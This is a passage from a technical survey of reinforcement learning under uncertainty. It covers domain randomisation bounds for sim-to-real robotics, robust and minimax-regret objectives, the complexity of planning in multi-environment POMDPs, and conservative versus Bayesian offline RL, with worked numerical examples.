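The step-by-step behaviour of $\pi^*_{\mathrm{DR}}$ is hard to describe, so Chen and colleagues compare it with a simpler policy that first identifies the system. In each round, this policy picks two of the remaining simulators and goes to the state where their predictions for some action differ most. It repeats that action until it has enough data, then discards the simulator that fits worse. After $M-1$ rounds, one simulator remains, and the policy acts optimally for it.

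The policy also has to reach each informative state without knowing which simulator matches the real system. It tries each simulator's best route in turn, for $2D$ steps each. There are up to $M$ routes in each of $M-1$ rounds, so its gap grows as $DM^2$.

Suppose the gap of this simple policy is at most $C$ in every simulator. Its average gap is then also at most $C$, and so is that of $\pi^*_{\mathrm{DR}}$, which has the highest average return of any policy. But an average gap of $C$ over $M$ simulators allows a gap of $MC$ in one and zero in the others, and the real system may be that one. This adds another factor of $M$, which turns $M^2$ into $M^3$.

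Training can produce a policy that does badly in one simulator in order to do better in the rest. In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, an agent has 1,000 steps and two buttons. The first button always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives less than 0.25 in 4,004 of the 4,005 simulators and 1 in the other. Trying the second button once loses more than 1,001 in total across the 4,004 simulators and can gain at most 500 in the other, so the trained policy never tries it. If the real system matches the exception, the policy collects 500 instead of a possible 1,000.

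When simulators may be arbitrarily similar, the comparison policy cannot always identify the right one. It follows the best policy for whichever remaining simulator has the highest predicted reward, and discards that simulator once its predictions are off by more than chance would explain. If the predictions hold, the agent earns roughly the predicted reward, even if the simulator is the wrong one. This policy's gap grows as $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and the averaging argument again multiplies it by $M$.

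Friction and mass can take infinitely many values, so $M$ is usually infinite. For this case, Chen and colleagues replace the factor $M$ from the averaging step with one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. They also assume that a policy's return changes smoothly between similar simulators. If ten parameters vary independently and a close match requires each to fall in the right tenth of its range, that probability is one in ten billion and the bound is too loose to be useful. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly warns that a range containing the true value helps little if training rarely draws values near it. Randomisation can still work with many parameters when only a few of them affect which action is best.

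### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

The limit on $D$ means that the agent can always recover from a mistake. Chen and colleagues give an example without this limit, which amounts to choosing among $M$ doors, each leading to a room the agent can never leave. Only one room gives any reward, at 1 per step. With ten doors and 1,000 steps, an agent that knows the right door collects a total reward of nearly 1,000, while any agent that doesn't know it averages about 100.

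The large gap does not mean that training has failed, because no policy could do better without knowing the door. Many robots face similar risks: a drone may crash, or a robotic hand may drop its cube, before the policy has learned how the machine behaves. So the bounds suit an arm that can always return to its starting position better than they suit a drone.

These bounds also assume that training finds the optimal policy and that the agent has finitely many actions. Earlier sections showed that finding the optimal policy can be hard. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all the bounds its authors know of require finitely many actions, whereas robot motors can usually take any command within a range.

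### Fitting the simulators to real data

Designers who have recordings from the real machine can use them to choose the parameter distribution, which is called offline domain randomisation. Fickinger and colleagues study a version that fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to $N$ recorded transitions by maximum likelihood:

$$(\hat\mu,\hat\Sigma)=\arg\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\bigl[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\bigr]$$

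A simulator with parameters $\xi$ has transition probabilities $P_\xi$. The designers fit a distribution over $\xi$, then train a policy on simulators drawn from it. According to Fickinger and colleagues, policies trained with an earlier algorithm of this kind, DROPO, transferred better on standard benchmarks than policies trained on uniform parameter ranges.

The estimate is provably consistent, meaning that as the data grow, the probability that it misses the true values by more than any fixed amount falls to zero. If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate as $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ change, the estimate converges to the true values with probability 1. Neither result establishes how much data designers need.

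The proof assumes that the real system is in the simulator family, that transition probabilities vary continuously with the parameters, and that the parameters lie in a bounded range. Every recorded transition must also have some minimum probability under every distribution the designers consider.

Identifiability is the strongest assumption. It requires that the only parameter distribution that reproduces the real transition probabilities, for the states and actions in the data, is the one that puts all its probability on the true parameters. If a robot stood still throughout the recording, the data contain no information about friction. Data from a walking robot may also be insufficient. If the data show only whether the robot slipped at each step, and it slipped on 30 per cent of steps, every distribution of slip probabilities with an average of 0.3 fits equally well.

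When the assumptions hold, the fitted distribution shrinks to a single point. This is correct with unlimited data, but it can happen long before the data justify it. Suppose designers push a cart ten times with the same force, and each measured speed is an unknown constant plus normal noise with known standard deviation $\sigma$. The fitted variance of the constant is the variation that the noise does not explain, or zero if none is left. It is zero 65 per cent of the time, even though the average of the ten measurements still has a standard error of $0.32\sigma$.

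The formula averages over $\xi$ separately for each transition, as if the parameters could change between pushes. The fitted $\Sigma$ therefore measures how much the parameters vary from push to push, not how unsure the designers are about a fixed constant. A Bayesian posterior would keep that uncertainty and narrow gradually with more data. If the fitted variance is zero, the designers are back to training in one simulator, which does not reward the policy for learning to adapt.

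### Does memory help real robots?

The first evidence comes from OpenAI's cube policy, which had a recurrent memory. In simulation, the policy needed about 5.6 seconds for its first turn of the whole cube and about 4 seconds for later ones. When the team wiped its memory partway through, the next turn took longer again. A small network could also predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80 per cent accuracy. It was much less accurate for the cube's mass, probably because mass matters less for this task.

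*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) compared policies with and without memory on a simulated four-legged robot. Its method, rapid motor adaptation, first trains a policy that receives eight numbers computed from the true friction, load, motor strength and other parameters. A second network then learns to estimate those numbers from the last half second of movements and commands, so the real robot doesn't need the true parameters.

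The policy with the second network succeeded in 73.5 per cent of simulated trials, close to the 76.2 per cent of a policy that received the true numbers. A memoryless policy trained on the same randomised simulators succeeded in 62.4 per cent, and a policy that used estimates of the physical parameters themselves succeeded in 56.5 per cent. Different combinations of parameters can have the same effect on movement, so the robot may be unable to tell them apart, but it only needs to know how to respond.

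With this method, the real robot crossed an oily patch in 90 per cent of runs and carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight. With the second network switched off, the robot stopped moving forward at loads above 8 kilograms, though it rarely fell. The remaining policy had been trained to expect the second network's estimate, so this result does not show how well a policy trained without memory would have done. To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues did not test the memoryless policy on it.

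Later projects use one policy for many machines. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained one recurrent network to imitate them all. The network has only 2,084 parameters and flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. The separate policies never demonstrate how to explore, but a quadrotor's ordinary movement quickly reveals how it responds to commands.

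In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a transformer with a long memory on randomly generated legged and wheeled robots. They tested it in simulation on ten robots it had never encountered, scoring each run from 0 to 1 by how far the robot moved towards a goal. The transformer averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained for each robot averaged 0.99. A transformer that received a description of the robot's body but had a much shorter memory averaged 0.78. A recurrent network trained the same way as the long-memory transformer averaged 0.37, so having a memory was not enough. The long-memory transformer also controlled four real robots without further training.

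Grooten and colleagues compared methods directly on unfamiliar cars, though only in a racing simulator. Their algorithm, SPARC, resembles rapid motor adaptation but trains the policy and the estimating network together. The table gives the percentage of about 100 unusual cars that completed a lap under each method, averaged over three training runs.

| Track | No memory | History as input | RMA | SPARC |
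|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | 95 | 93 | 97 | 98 |
| Nürburgring | 82 | 87 | 78 | 89 |
| Catalunya | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

SPARC was best or tied for best on every track, but simply giving a policy its recent history helped only at the Nürburgring. In tests with simulated walking robots in unfamiliar winds, adding a history raised the average return from 5,725 to 8,760 for one robot but lowered it from 2,496 to 1,535 for another. The best policy with memory is never worse than the best memoryless one on the training distribution, but this guarantee does not extend to cars or winds outside it. After an update to the game's physics, SPARC failed to finish with fewer than 5 per cent of the unusual cars, compared with about 10 per cent for a policy that received each car's parameters.

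### How wide should the ranges be?

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of randomisation ranges for a humanoid robot. The error in the robot's forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The errors in sideways movement and turning hardly changed, so the best width depends on the task as well as the robot.

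Transfer also depends on which parameters vary. In the bicycle project, randomising the motor controller's settings brought no clear benefit on the real machine. For robot arms controlled from camera images, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the lighting, background or clutter, although varying everything worked best.

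Tests in simulation can exaggerate the benefit of training on randomised simulators. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balancing a pole scored 643 after training with parameters that varied by up to 10 per cent, compared with 440 after training with fixed ones. But the test episodes also used randomised parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how a real quadrotor would perform.

OpenAI's team adjusted the ranges automatically during training. Their algorithm starts with one calibrated simulator. It repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its range and tests the policy there, then widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. They compared this with ranges set by hand on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. The scores are average numbers of successes in a row, up to a maximum of 50:

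| Ranges | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Adaptive, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Adaptive, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but one scored five times as high on the real hand. Each real score is an average of only ten trials, and the last policy also benefited from more computing power. Real scores can also change for other reasons. When the team retested a policy from their earlier work after modifying the hand, its score fell from 18.8 to 4.0.

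Using a cube with built-in sensors, the best policy completed half of a difficult scramble in six of ten trials and the whole scramble in two. When it relied on cameras alone, it completed half the scramble twice and never completed the whole.

Widening the ranges gradually also makes training easier. Policies learned more slowly when the team used wide ranges from the start, and slowest with the widest ranges. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large ranges can make training break down altogether. Its method starts widening them only once the policy succeeds often enough.

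Adaptive ranges widen as the policy improves, whether or not the new values are plausible for the real machine. This suits a policy with memory, which can learn to narrow down the possible values. A memoryless policy has to compromise across all the values it might meet, so its designers have more reason to measure the machine first and randomise only what remains uncertain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends this approach for precise tasks.

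## Should a policy do well on average or in the worst possible environment?

Domain randomisation trains a policy to get a high average return over many simulators, but the designers may have only one robot, and it may resemble the simulator where the policy does worst. They could instead choose the policy whose worst return is highest. Or they could measure how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each environment, and choose the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

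### Three aims

Let $V_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $i$, $V_i^*$ the highest return that any policy can reach there, and $w_i$ the environment's prior probability. The three aims are then

$$\max_\pi\sum_i w_iV_i(\pi),\qquad \max_\pi\min_i V_i(\pi),\qquad \min_\pi\max_i\bigl[V_i^*-V_i(\pi)\bigr]$$

The first aim is the Bayesian one from the earlier sections, and a policy that achieves the second is called robust. The shortfall in the square brackets is the policy's regret, so the third aim is called minimax regret.

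Suppose there are two environments, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the designers can choose among four policies:

| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Average | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Even | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Compromise | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Specialist in B | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |

The specialist in A has the best average, the even policy has the best worst case, and the compromise has the smallest regret. Securing the best worst case lowers the average considerably here. The even policy scores 1 more than the compromise in B but 4 less in A, so its average is 3.5 lower. Which policy has the best average depends on the prior. If the probability of A were between 0.2 and 0.6, the compromise would have the best average as well as the smallest regret.

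Regret needs no prior, and it is unaffected by environments where no policy can do anything useful. If the list also included a maze with no exit, every policy would earn 0 there, so all four would have a worst return of 0 and the worst-case aim could not distinguish them. Their regret in that maze would also be 0, so the compromise would still have the smallest regret overall.

But an option that nobody would choose can change which policy has the smallest regret. Suppose the designers discover a fifth policy that earns −10 in A and 12 in B. Its largest regret is 20, the highest of all. It also raises the best possible return in B from 5 to 12, which increases the largest regret to 9 for the compromise and 8 for the even policy. Designers who have to pick a single policy should now switch to the even one, although neither policy's returns have changed.

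Training for small regret also requires an estimate of $V_i^*$, which is usually unknown. In a simulator, designers can train a second agent on an environment and use its return as the estimate. They can then give the main agent more practice in the environments where its return is furthest below the estimate. If both agents do equally badly in an environment, though, the estimated regret is zero and the main agent gets no extra practice there, even though it needs it.

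### Candidates without a prior

A multi-environment MDP is a latent MDP without the prior, so the agent has a list of possible environments but no probabilities for them. In a multi-environment POMDP, part of the ordinary state is hidden as well.

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) illustrates the model with a card game. A deck has two cards of one type and one of the other, and the player must guess which type is duplicated. Before guessing, the player may draw a card at random, look at it and put it back, as often as the rules allow.

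Suppose the rules allow only one draw, and the prior probability that type 2 is duplicated is 3/4. Drawing a type 2 card raises that probability to 6/7, and drawing a type 1 card lowers it only to 3/5, so always guessing type 2 is best on average. This strategy wins 75 per cent of the time on average, but it never wins if type 1 is duplicated. A player who guesses the type just drawn wins two thirds of the time with either deck, which is the highest win rate any strategy can guarantee.

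With unlimited draws, the two aims no longer conflict. A player who draws 101 cards and guesses the more frequent type is right over 99.9 per cent of the time with either deck. Bordais and Raskin prove a general version of this for goals that the agent either achieves or does not. If every environment has a positive prior probability, the agent can bring its average chance of success arbitrarily close to 1 if and only if it can do so in every environment. A policy that succeeds 99 per cent of the time on average must succeed at least 96 per cent of the time in an environment with a probability of 1/4, because a failure rate above 4 per cent there would be enough to push the average failure rate above 1 per cent. The choice of aim therefore matters most when the agent cannot learn enough, or when the drawbacks of learning outweigh its benefits.

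### Why randomising helps again

An agent with a memory gains nothing by randomising its actions when it maximises an average over environments, but randomising can help when it maximises its worst-case reward. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show this with a one-step example in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*. The agent has four actions and does not know which of two states it starts in. Action $b$ earns 1 from the first state and nothing from the second, while action $a$ does the reverse. Tossing a coin between $a$ and $b$ guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, but tossing a coin between the other two actions, $c$ and $d$, guarantees 0.75, although neither is the best action in either state.

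Suppose, for example, that $c$ earns 0.9 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, while $d$ earns 0.6 in the first and 0.9 in the second. Either action alone guarantees only 0.6, but a coin toss between them earns 0.75 on average in both states. The earlier argument against randomising, that an average cannot exceed its largest term, still holds within each environment, but the largest term can come from a different action in each.

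The guarantee applies to the expected return before the coin lands, and it assumes that whoever picks the environment may know the policy but not the result of the toss. An adversary who saw the result first could limit the agent's return to 0.6.

Brice and colleagues prove that an agent facing $n$ possible environments can achieve the best worst-case return by randomising among at most $n$ deterministic policies. The agent draws one policy at random before it starts and follows it throughout. With two environments, each deterministic policy is a point on a graph whose axes show its return in each environment. Mixing two policies gives any point on the line between them, so the possible mixtures fill a polygon. The best worst-case return is reached at a point on the polygon's edge, and the agent can get to any such point by mixing the policies at the two ends of that edge.

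### The least favourable prior

The best worst-case return equals the best average return under the most unhelpful prior:

$$\max_\pi\min_i V_i(\pi)=\min_{w}\max_\pi\sum_i w_iV_i(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ may be a mixture. Bordais and Raskin prove a version of this for success probabilities in tasks that may go on forever. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, use it for total rewards over a fixed number of steps.

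In the table of four policies, the least favourable prior gives A a probability of 0.2. The highest average return under this prior is 4, the same as the even policy's guaranteed return, and every other prior allows a higher average. A designer who wants the best guarantee therefore accepts the same return as one who believes the least favourable prior.

However, maximising the average under that prior does not necessarily produce a robust policy. At 0.2, the even policy, the compromise and the specialist in B all average 4, so an algorithm might return any of the three, even though the specialist in B guarantees nothing.

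### How hard is it to plan for the worst case?

Brice and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy guarantees a given return within a fixed number of steps in a multi-environment POMDP. Planning in a single POMDP is also PSPACE-complete, so allowing several environments does not raise the complexity class. Without a prior over the environments, the agent cannot form a single belief across them, so it keeps a separate belief about the hidden state for each one. It rules out an environment after observing something that could not happen there.

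Bovy and colleagues compare many special cases. A single MDP whose state is fully visible can be solved in polynomial time. With several possible environments, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Latent MDPs with a known prior are already PSPACE-hard, so the worst-case aim does not cause this jump. If the agent receives no observations, or if nothing happens by chance, planning is NP-complete for both one POMDP and several.

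Restricting the agent's memory can make the worst-case problem harder than the average one. For a single POMDP, finding the best policy that uses only the current observation and the step number is NP-complete. Finding the policy of this kind with the best worst-case performance across several environments is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which most complexity theorists expect to be harder than NP.

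The polynomials arise because an agent without memory cannot pick a policy at random at the start and remember which one it drew. It has to randomise separately at each step, and the probabilities multiply. For an agent that observes nothing, Bovy and colleagues find a sharp threshold in how the difficulty of planning depends on memory. Planning is NP-complete if the agent has at least as many memory states as there are environments, because it can then remember which of the $n$ action sequences it drew, but with only some fixed fraction of that number, planning becomes as hard as solving the polynomials.

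Exact planning remains limited to short tasks. In a robot navigation problem with 48 states and two environments, Brice and colleagues' algorithm planned two steps in 0.02 seconds, while the only earlier tool took 304 seconds. But planning six steps took 15 minutes, and the longest plan it completed on any problem had seven steps.

### Can the environment change at every step?

In all these models, the adversary chooses once and the environment then stays fixed. Much of the older theory of robust MDPs makes a more pessimistic assumption, called rectangularity. It treats the transition probabilities for each state, or each state and action, as separately uncertain. If $U(s,a)$ is the set of possible transition probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$, the planner can solve

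$$v(s)=\max_a\min_{P\in U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr]$$

almost as easily as an ordinary Bellman equation, with no need for memory. The price is that the agent can no longer learn from experience.

Grand-Clément's two-action example shows how large that price can be. The first action reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. Suppose $p$ is either 0.2 or 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.9. The best guaranteed return depends on when the adversary may choose $p$:

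| When the adversary chooses $p$ | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Once, and tells the agent | 3.8 |
| Once, in secret | 3.3 |
| Again before every action | 2.4 |
| Again after seeing every action | 0.95 |

If $p$ stays fixed, the agent can follow whichever value the evidence favours, and it soon does nearly as well as if it knew $p$. If the adversary can change $p$ before every action, the agent can learn nothing from past results and can only toss a coin. In the last case, each action succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The equation above also gives 20 per cent, because it treats both actions as if they could be bad at once, which is impossible for any single value of $p$.

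Brice and colleagues note that letting the environment change at each step can be needlessly conservative when the real environment is fixed. This pessimistic model suits a drone in gusting wind better than a robot carrying an unknown but constant load.

### When a worst-case policy refuses to learn

Brice and colleagues favour optimising for the worst case when several models are plausible and nobody can defend a particular prior over them. A policy that maximises the average under an arbitrary prior can then perform very poorly in one of the models, as in the card game with one draw.

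The main argument against optimising for the worst case is that it can discourage learning. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and another gives the same reward with an unknown probability anywhere from 0 to 1. In the worst case the second lever never gives a reward, so each pull yields 0.5 less on average than the first. A worst-case agent will therefore never try it, even with a million pulls left.

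A worst-case agent refuses to learn when, in one of the possible environments, the experiment brings only a loss. In other tasks it still gathers information. In the two-door problem, it looks before it opens a door, because looking helps wherever the reward is, and the card player who wants a guarantee draws as many cards as possible.

Minimising regret makes the agent try the unknown lever. With 100 pulls, ignoring it leads to a regret of 50 if it always pays, while trying it ten times and then giving up leads to a regret of only 5 if it never pays.

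### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning is a practical test of these aims because the dataset does not show the results of some actions and the agent cannot try them during training. Most offline methods are conservative, either keeping the policy close to the actions in the data or reducing the predicted reward of unfamiliar ones.

Ni and colleagues show that a common form of conservatism is equivalent to optimising for the worst case. Methods that consider only actions in the dataset are solving a robust MDP in which any other action might lead to a dead end that gives the lowest possible reward forever. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an untried action has a worst-case value of −100, so the policy never takes it.

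*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) argues that the agent should instead change its behaviour as it learns more during the test. In one example, most of the data come from a city's main roads, but a few trips suggest that a side street is faster. A conservative policy stays on the main road, while an adaptive one tries the side street and turns back if it meets unexpected conditions.

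Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes and the side street takes 10 if it is clear. If the side street is blocked, turning back makes the whole trip 25 minutes. An adaptive policy tries the side street and turns back if necessary. If the street is equally likely to be clear or blocked, this policy averages 17.5 minutes, and its largest regret is 5 minutes, compared with 10 for the main road. But its worst trip takes 25 minutes rather than 20, so a designer who cares only about the worst case should still choose the main road. Adaptation reduces the loss from trying an uncertain option, but the best policy still depends on which aim the designer chooses.

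Ghosh and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, APE-V, which trains several networks to predict returns, each representing one possible environment. The policy receives the current state and a weight for each network, and it learns to act well for many sets of weights. During the test, APE-V compares each network's prediction with the reward that follows plus the network's own prediction for the next state, then lowers the weights of networks that predicted badly. Updating the weights this way avoids modelling how every pixel of an image will change, but it is only a rough substitute for Bayes' rule, since a network's predictions can be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

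One test of APE-V used a room with four doors, where a picture showed which door was unlocked. When the agent misread the picture, it could try another door, and it often escaped even if only one of its networks had read the picture correctly. A conservative policy did badly in such cases because a single mistaken network could make the right door look like a bad choice.

The benefit was smaller in Procgen's Maze game. After training on data from 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31 per cent of new ones, compared with 23 per cent for a conservative version. With 1,000 training mazes the figures were 79 and 75 per cent, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

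On D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots, the gains were also small. APE-V scored 90.3 on one walking dataset, against 87.9 for the conservative method it builds on, but on a hopping dataset it scored 98.5 against 101.8. Ghosh and colleagues think these datasets rarely leave the agent with several distinct strategies to choose between. APE-V also keeps some conservatism when it trains its networks, so these experiments do not test the approach without it.

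### What happens without conservatism?

Ni and colleagues removed the conservatism altogether in an algorithm called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". They first tried the idea on their two-lever example, where the data came from only one lever, which gave a reward half the time. They trained a set of models on these data, and the models' predictions differed from each other about ten times as much for the unseen lever as for the familiar one.

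A conservative agent subtracts a penalty proportional to this disagreement. With a large enough penalty, it pulled the familiar lever for all 100 steps of the test, regardless of how much reward the other lever gave. The Bayesian agent tried the unseen lever briefly and then settled on whichever seemed better. It got slightly less reward than the conservative agent when the unseen lever was worse, and much more when it was better.

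Larger problems are harder because agents without conservatism tend to overestimate the value of untried actions. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the network's predictions for them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the action with the highest prediction, which averages about 1.5. An agent learning online would try the action and correct the mistake, but offline the inflated prediction stays and becomes part of the training target for earlier states.

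NEUBAY reduces this problem by simulating many steps ahead in its learned models. If a simulated run lasts $H$ steps, the training target for the first action is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H\,Q(\hat h_H,\hat a_H)$$

where $\hat r$ are the rewards that the model predicts and $Q$ is the network's prediction for the history and action at the end of the run. The longer the run, the less that last prediction counts. Suppose each use of $Q$ adds an error of 1 to the errors already in it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total error settles at

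$$\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}$$

which is 99 for one-step runs, 19 for five steps, 1.1 for 64 steps and 0.006 for 512 steps.

Designers usually keep simulated runs short, often below 20 steps, because a model's errors accumulate. NEUBAY instead ends a run when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and here limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps.

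To test whether long simulations mattered, Ni and colleagues made NEUBAY stop its simulations at lower levels of disagreement, without changing the rest of the algorithm. With the strictest limit, its average score on the walking and running tasks in D4RL fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The predicted returns in the failed runs were far above the real ones. This is good evidence that short simulations cause overestimation when nothing else limits it.

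### Where conservative methods still win

Ni and colleagues then compared NEUBAY with published methods on 33 datasets, which they grouped by how well the agent that collected the data had performed and how much variety the data contained:

| Type of dataset | Number | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate variety | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, little variety | 15 | 3 |

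NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven datasets, although only three of those leads were statistically significant. Conservative methods did better overall. On the 12 D4RL walking and running datasets, the best conservative method averaged 83.6 and NEUBAY averaged 80.1. On six datasets in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, a conservative method scored 64.9 and NEUBAY scored 28.8.

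Conservatism has a clear advantage when the data are decent but narrow, because copying the behaviour in the data is then fairly safe and the models have little data on anything else. On one such hopping dataset, adding a penalty for disagreement between models raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the robot mazes, however, even a small penalty made NEUBAY much worse. NEUBAY's failure in the mazes probably has more to do with poor models of the robot's contact with the ground and walls than with too little caution.

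Across the D4RL walking and running tasks, a small penalty barely changed NEUBAY's average score, while the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. The best penalty varied by dataset. Ni and colleagues chose other settings by testing in the real environment, as did the developers of earlier methods. Designers who have only logged data cannot do that, so they may not match these scores.

These benchmarks also provide little evidence about whether the agents adapt. When Ni and colleagues removed NEUBAY's memory, its average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and on a similar collection, NeoRL, it rose from 64.7 to 66.8. Most of its success on these tasks must therefore come from something other than learning during the test. Memory mattered far more in four of the robot mazes, where removing it cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

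In a later position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should prepare a policy to keep improving after deployment. If conservative training reduces an action's probability almost to zero, the policy may rarely try it in later training and so never learn that it is good. They propose scoring policies over several test episodes, as in meta-RL, but accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

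The case for caution is also stronger when some actions are disastrous, because a Bayesian agent avoids a disastrous action only if some of its models predict the disaster. If nobody took that action in the log used to train the models, all of them may fail to predict it. A penalty on unfamiliar actions can still keep the agent from taking the action, as long as the models disagree enough to show that it is unfamiliar.

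## What happens when the real environment lies outside the assumed set?

Bayes' rule only rescales the probabilities that candidate environments already have. If the prior gives the real environment zero probability, the agent will still give it zero probability after any amount of experience, however well that environment fits the evidence.

### Confident in a wrong answer

Suppose the robot from the earlier sections allows for only two floors, ice with a slip probability of 0.8 and dry floor with a slip probability of 0.2, but on the real floor it slips half the time. Each slip still multiplies the odds of ice by four, and each firm step divides them by four. Slips and firm steps are equally common, so the odds don't trend toward either floor in the long run.

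After 100 steps, though, there is a 76 per cent chance that slips and firm steps differ in number by at least four, which makes the odds at least 256 to 1 in favour of one candidate. The robot is then over 99 per cent sure of a wrong answer. If it keeps walking, it will eventually become just as sure of the other wrong answer, and it will never settle on either. If the real slip probability were 0.6, slips would outnumber firm steps in the long run and the robot would settle on ice, the nearer of the two candidates.

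When the real environment lies outside the assumed set, an agent can keep losing reward indefinitely. Suppose a brisk step earns a robot 1 if its footing is firm and loses 1 if it slips, while a cautious step always earns 0.2 and still shows how slippery the floor is. On the real floor, brisk steps average zero, so the robot should always step cautiously. Instead, it walks briskly whenever it believes the floor is dry, about half the time on average, and so earns about 0.1 less per step than if it were always cautious, however long it walks.

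A small change to the prior would fix this. If the robot assigned 1 per cent of its prior to a slip probability of 0.5 and split the rest equally between ice and dry floor, it would be about 99 per cent sure of the right answer after 20 slips in 40 steps. Statisticians call this small prior weight on the truth a "grain of truth". Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that a grain of truth is enough only when the agent has plenty of time. A website recommending articles, for example, may have only a few chances before a new visitor leaves.

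### What a slightly wrong prior costs

For short tasks, Simchowitz and colleagues bound the loss from using posterior sampling with the wrong prior in a bandit problem. Let $\epsilon$ be the total variation distance between the right prior and the wrong one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent acts for $H$ steps, its expected total reward with the wrong prior differs from what it would earn with the right one by at most

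$$2H^2\epsilon$$

The proof shows that, on average, the two priors lead to beliefs at most $2\epsilon$ apart at each step. The chance that they lead to different actions at that step is therefore at most $2\epsilon$, and the chance of any difference over the whole episode is at most $2H\epsilon$. Such a difference can change the total reward by at most $H$, so the expected total reward changes by at most $2H^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, this bound is 2 for ten steps. For 50 steps it is 50, which is the most the agent could earn, so the bound is uninformative.

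Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about $H^2\epsilon/2$, when there are many more actions than steps and $\epsilon$ is far below $1/H$. The loss therefore does grow quadratically with $H$ in the worst case. An agent would have the same expected loss if it had a chance $\epsilon$ of making a mistake at each step and then lost reward on every later step.

An agent that plans exactly is less sensitive. Any policy's total reward lies between 0 and $H$, so replacing one prior by the other changes its expected return by at most $\epsilon H$. An agent using the wrong prior can overestimate the return of the policy it chooses by that much and underestimate the return of the truly best policy by the same amount, so it loses at most $2\epsilon H$. For 50 steps and $\epsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 1.

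Neither bound helps when the prior leaves out the real environment altogether. A prior that is certain of a slip probability of 0.80 and one that is certain of 0.79 are at the maximum distance of 1, although the two floors are nearly the same. A more useful bound for this case depends on how differently the environments behave. Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, use one of the form

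$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P$$

for the error in a policy's predicted return. Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the rewards, $\epsilon_P$ is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Misidentifying the task adds to both errors. If the robot has the rewards right and misjudges the slip probability by 0.01, $\epsilon_P$ is 0.02, and with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 the prediction is off by at most 1.8. If it mistakes 0.5 for 0.8, the bound is 54, although returns can only lie between −10 and 10.

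### Extending what the agent knows by a straight line

An agent can reach beyond its training contexts if it knows how the environment changes with its parameters. Chapman and colleagues train in a single context $c_0$ and estimate other contexts from the rate of change there. If action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $f^{c_0}(s,a)$ in the training context, they approximate the result in context $c$ by

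$$f^{c_0}(s,a)+\partial_c f^{c_0}(s,a)\,(c-c_0)$$

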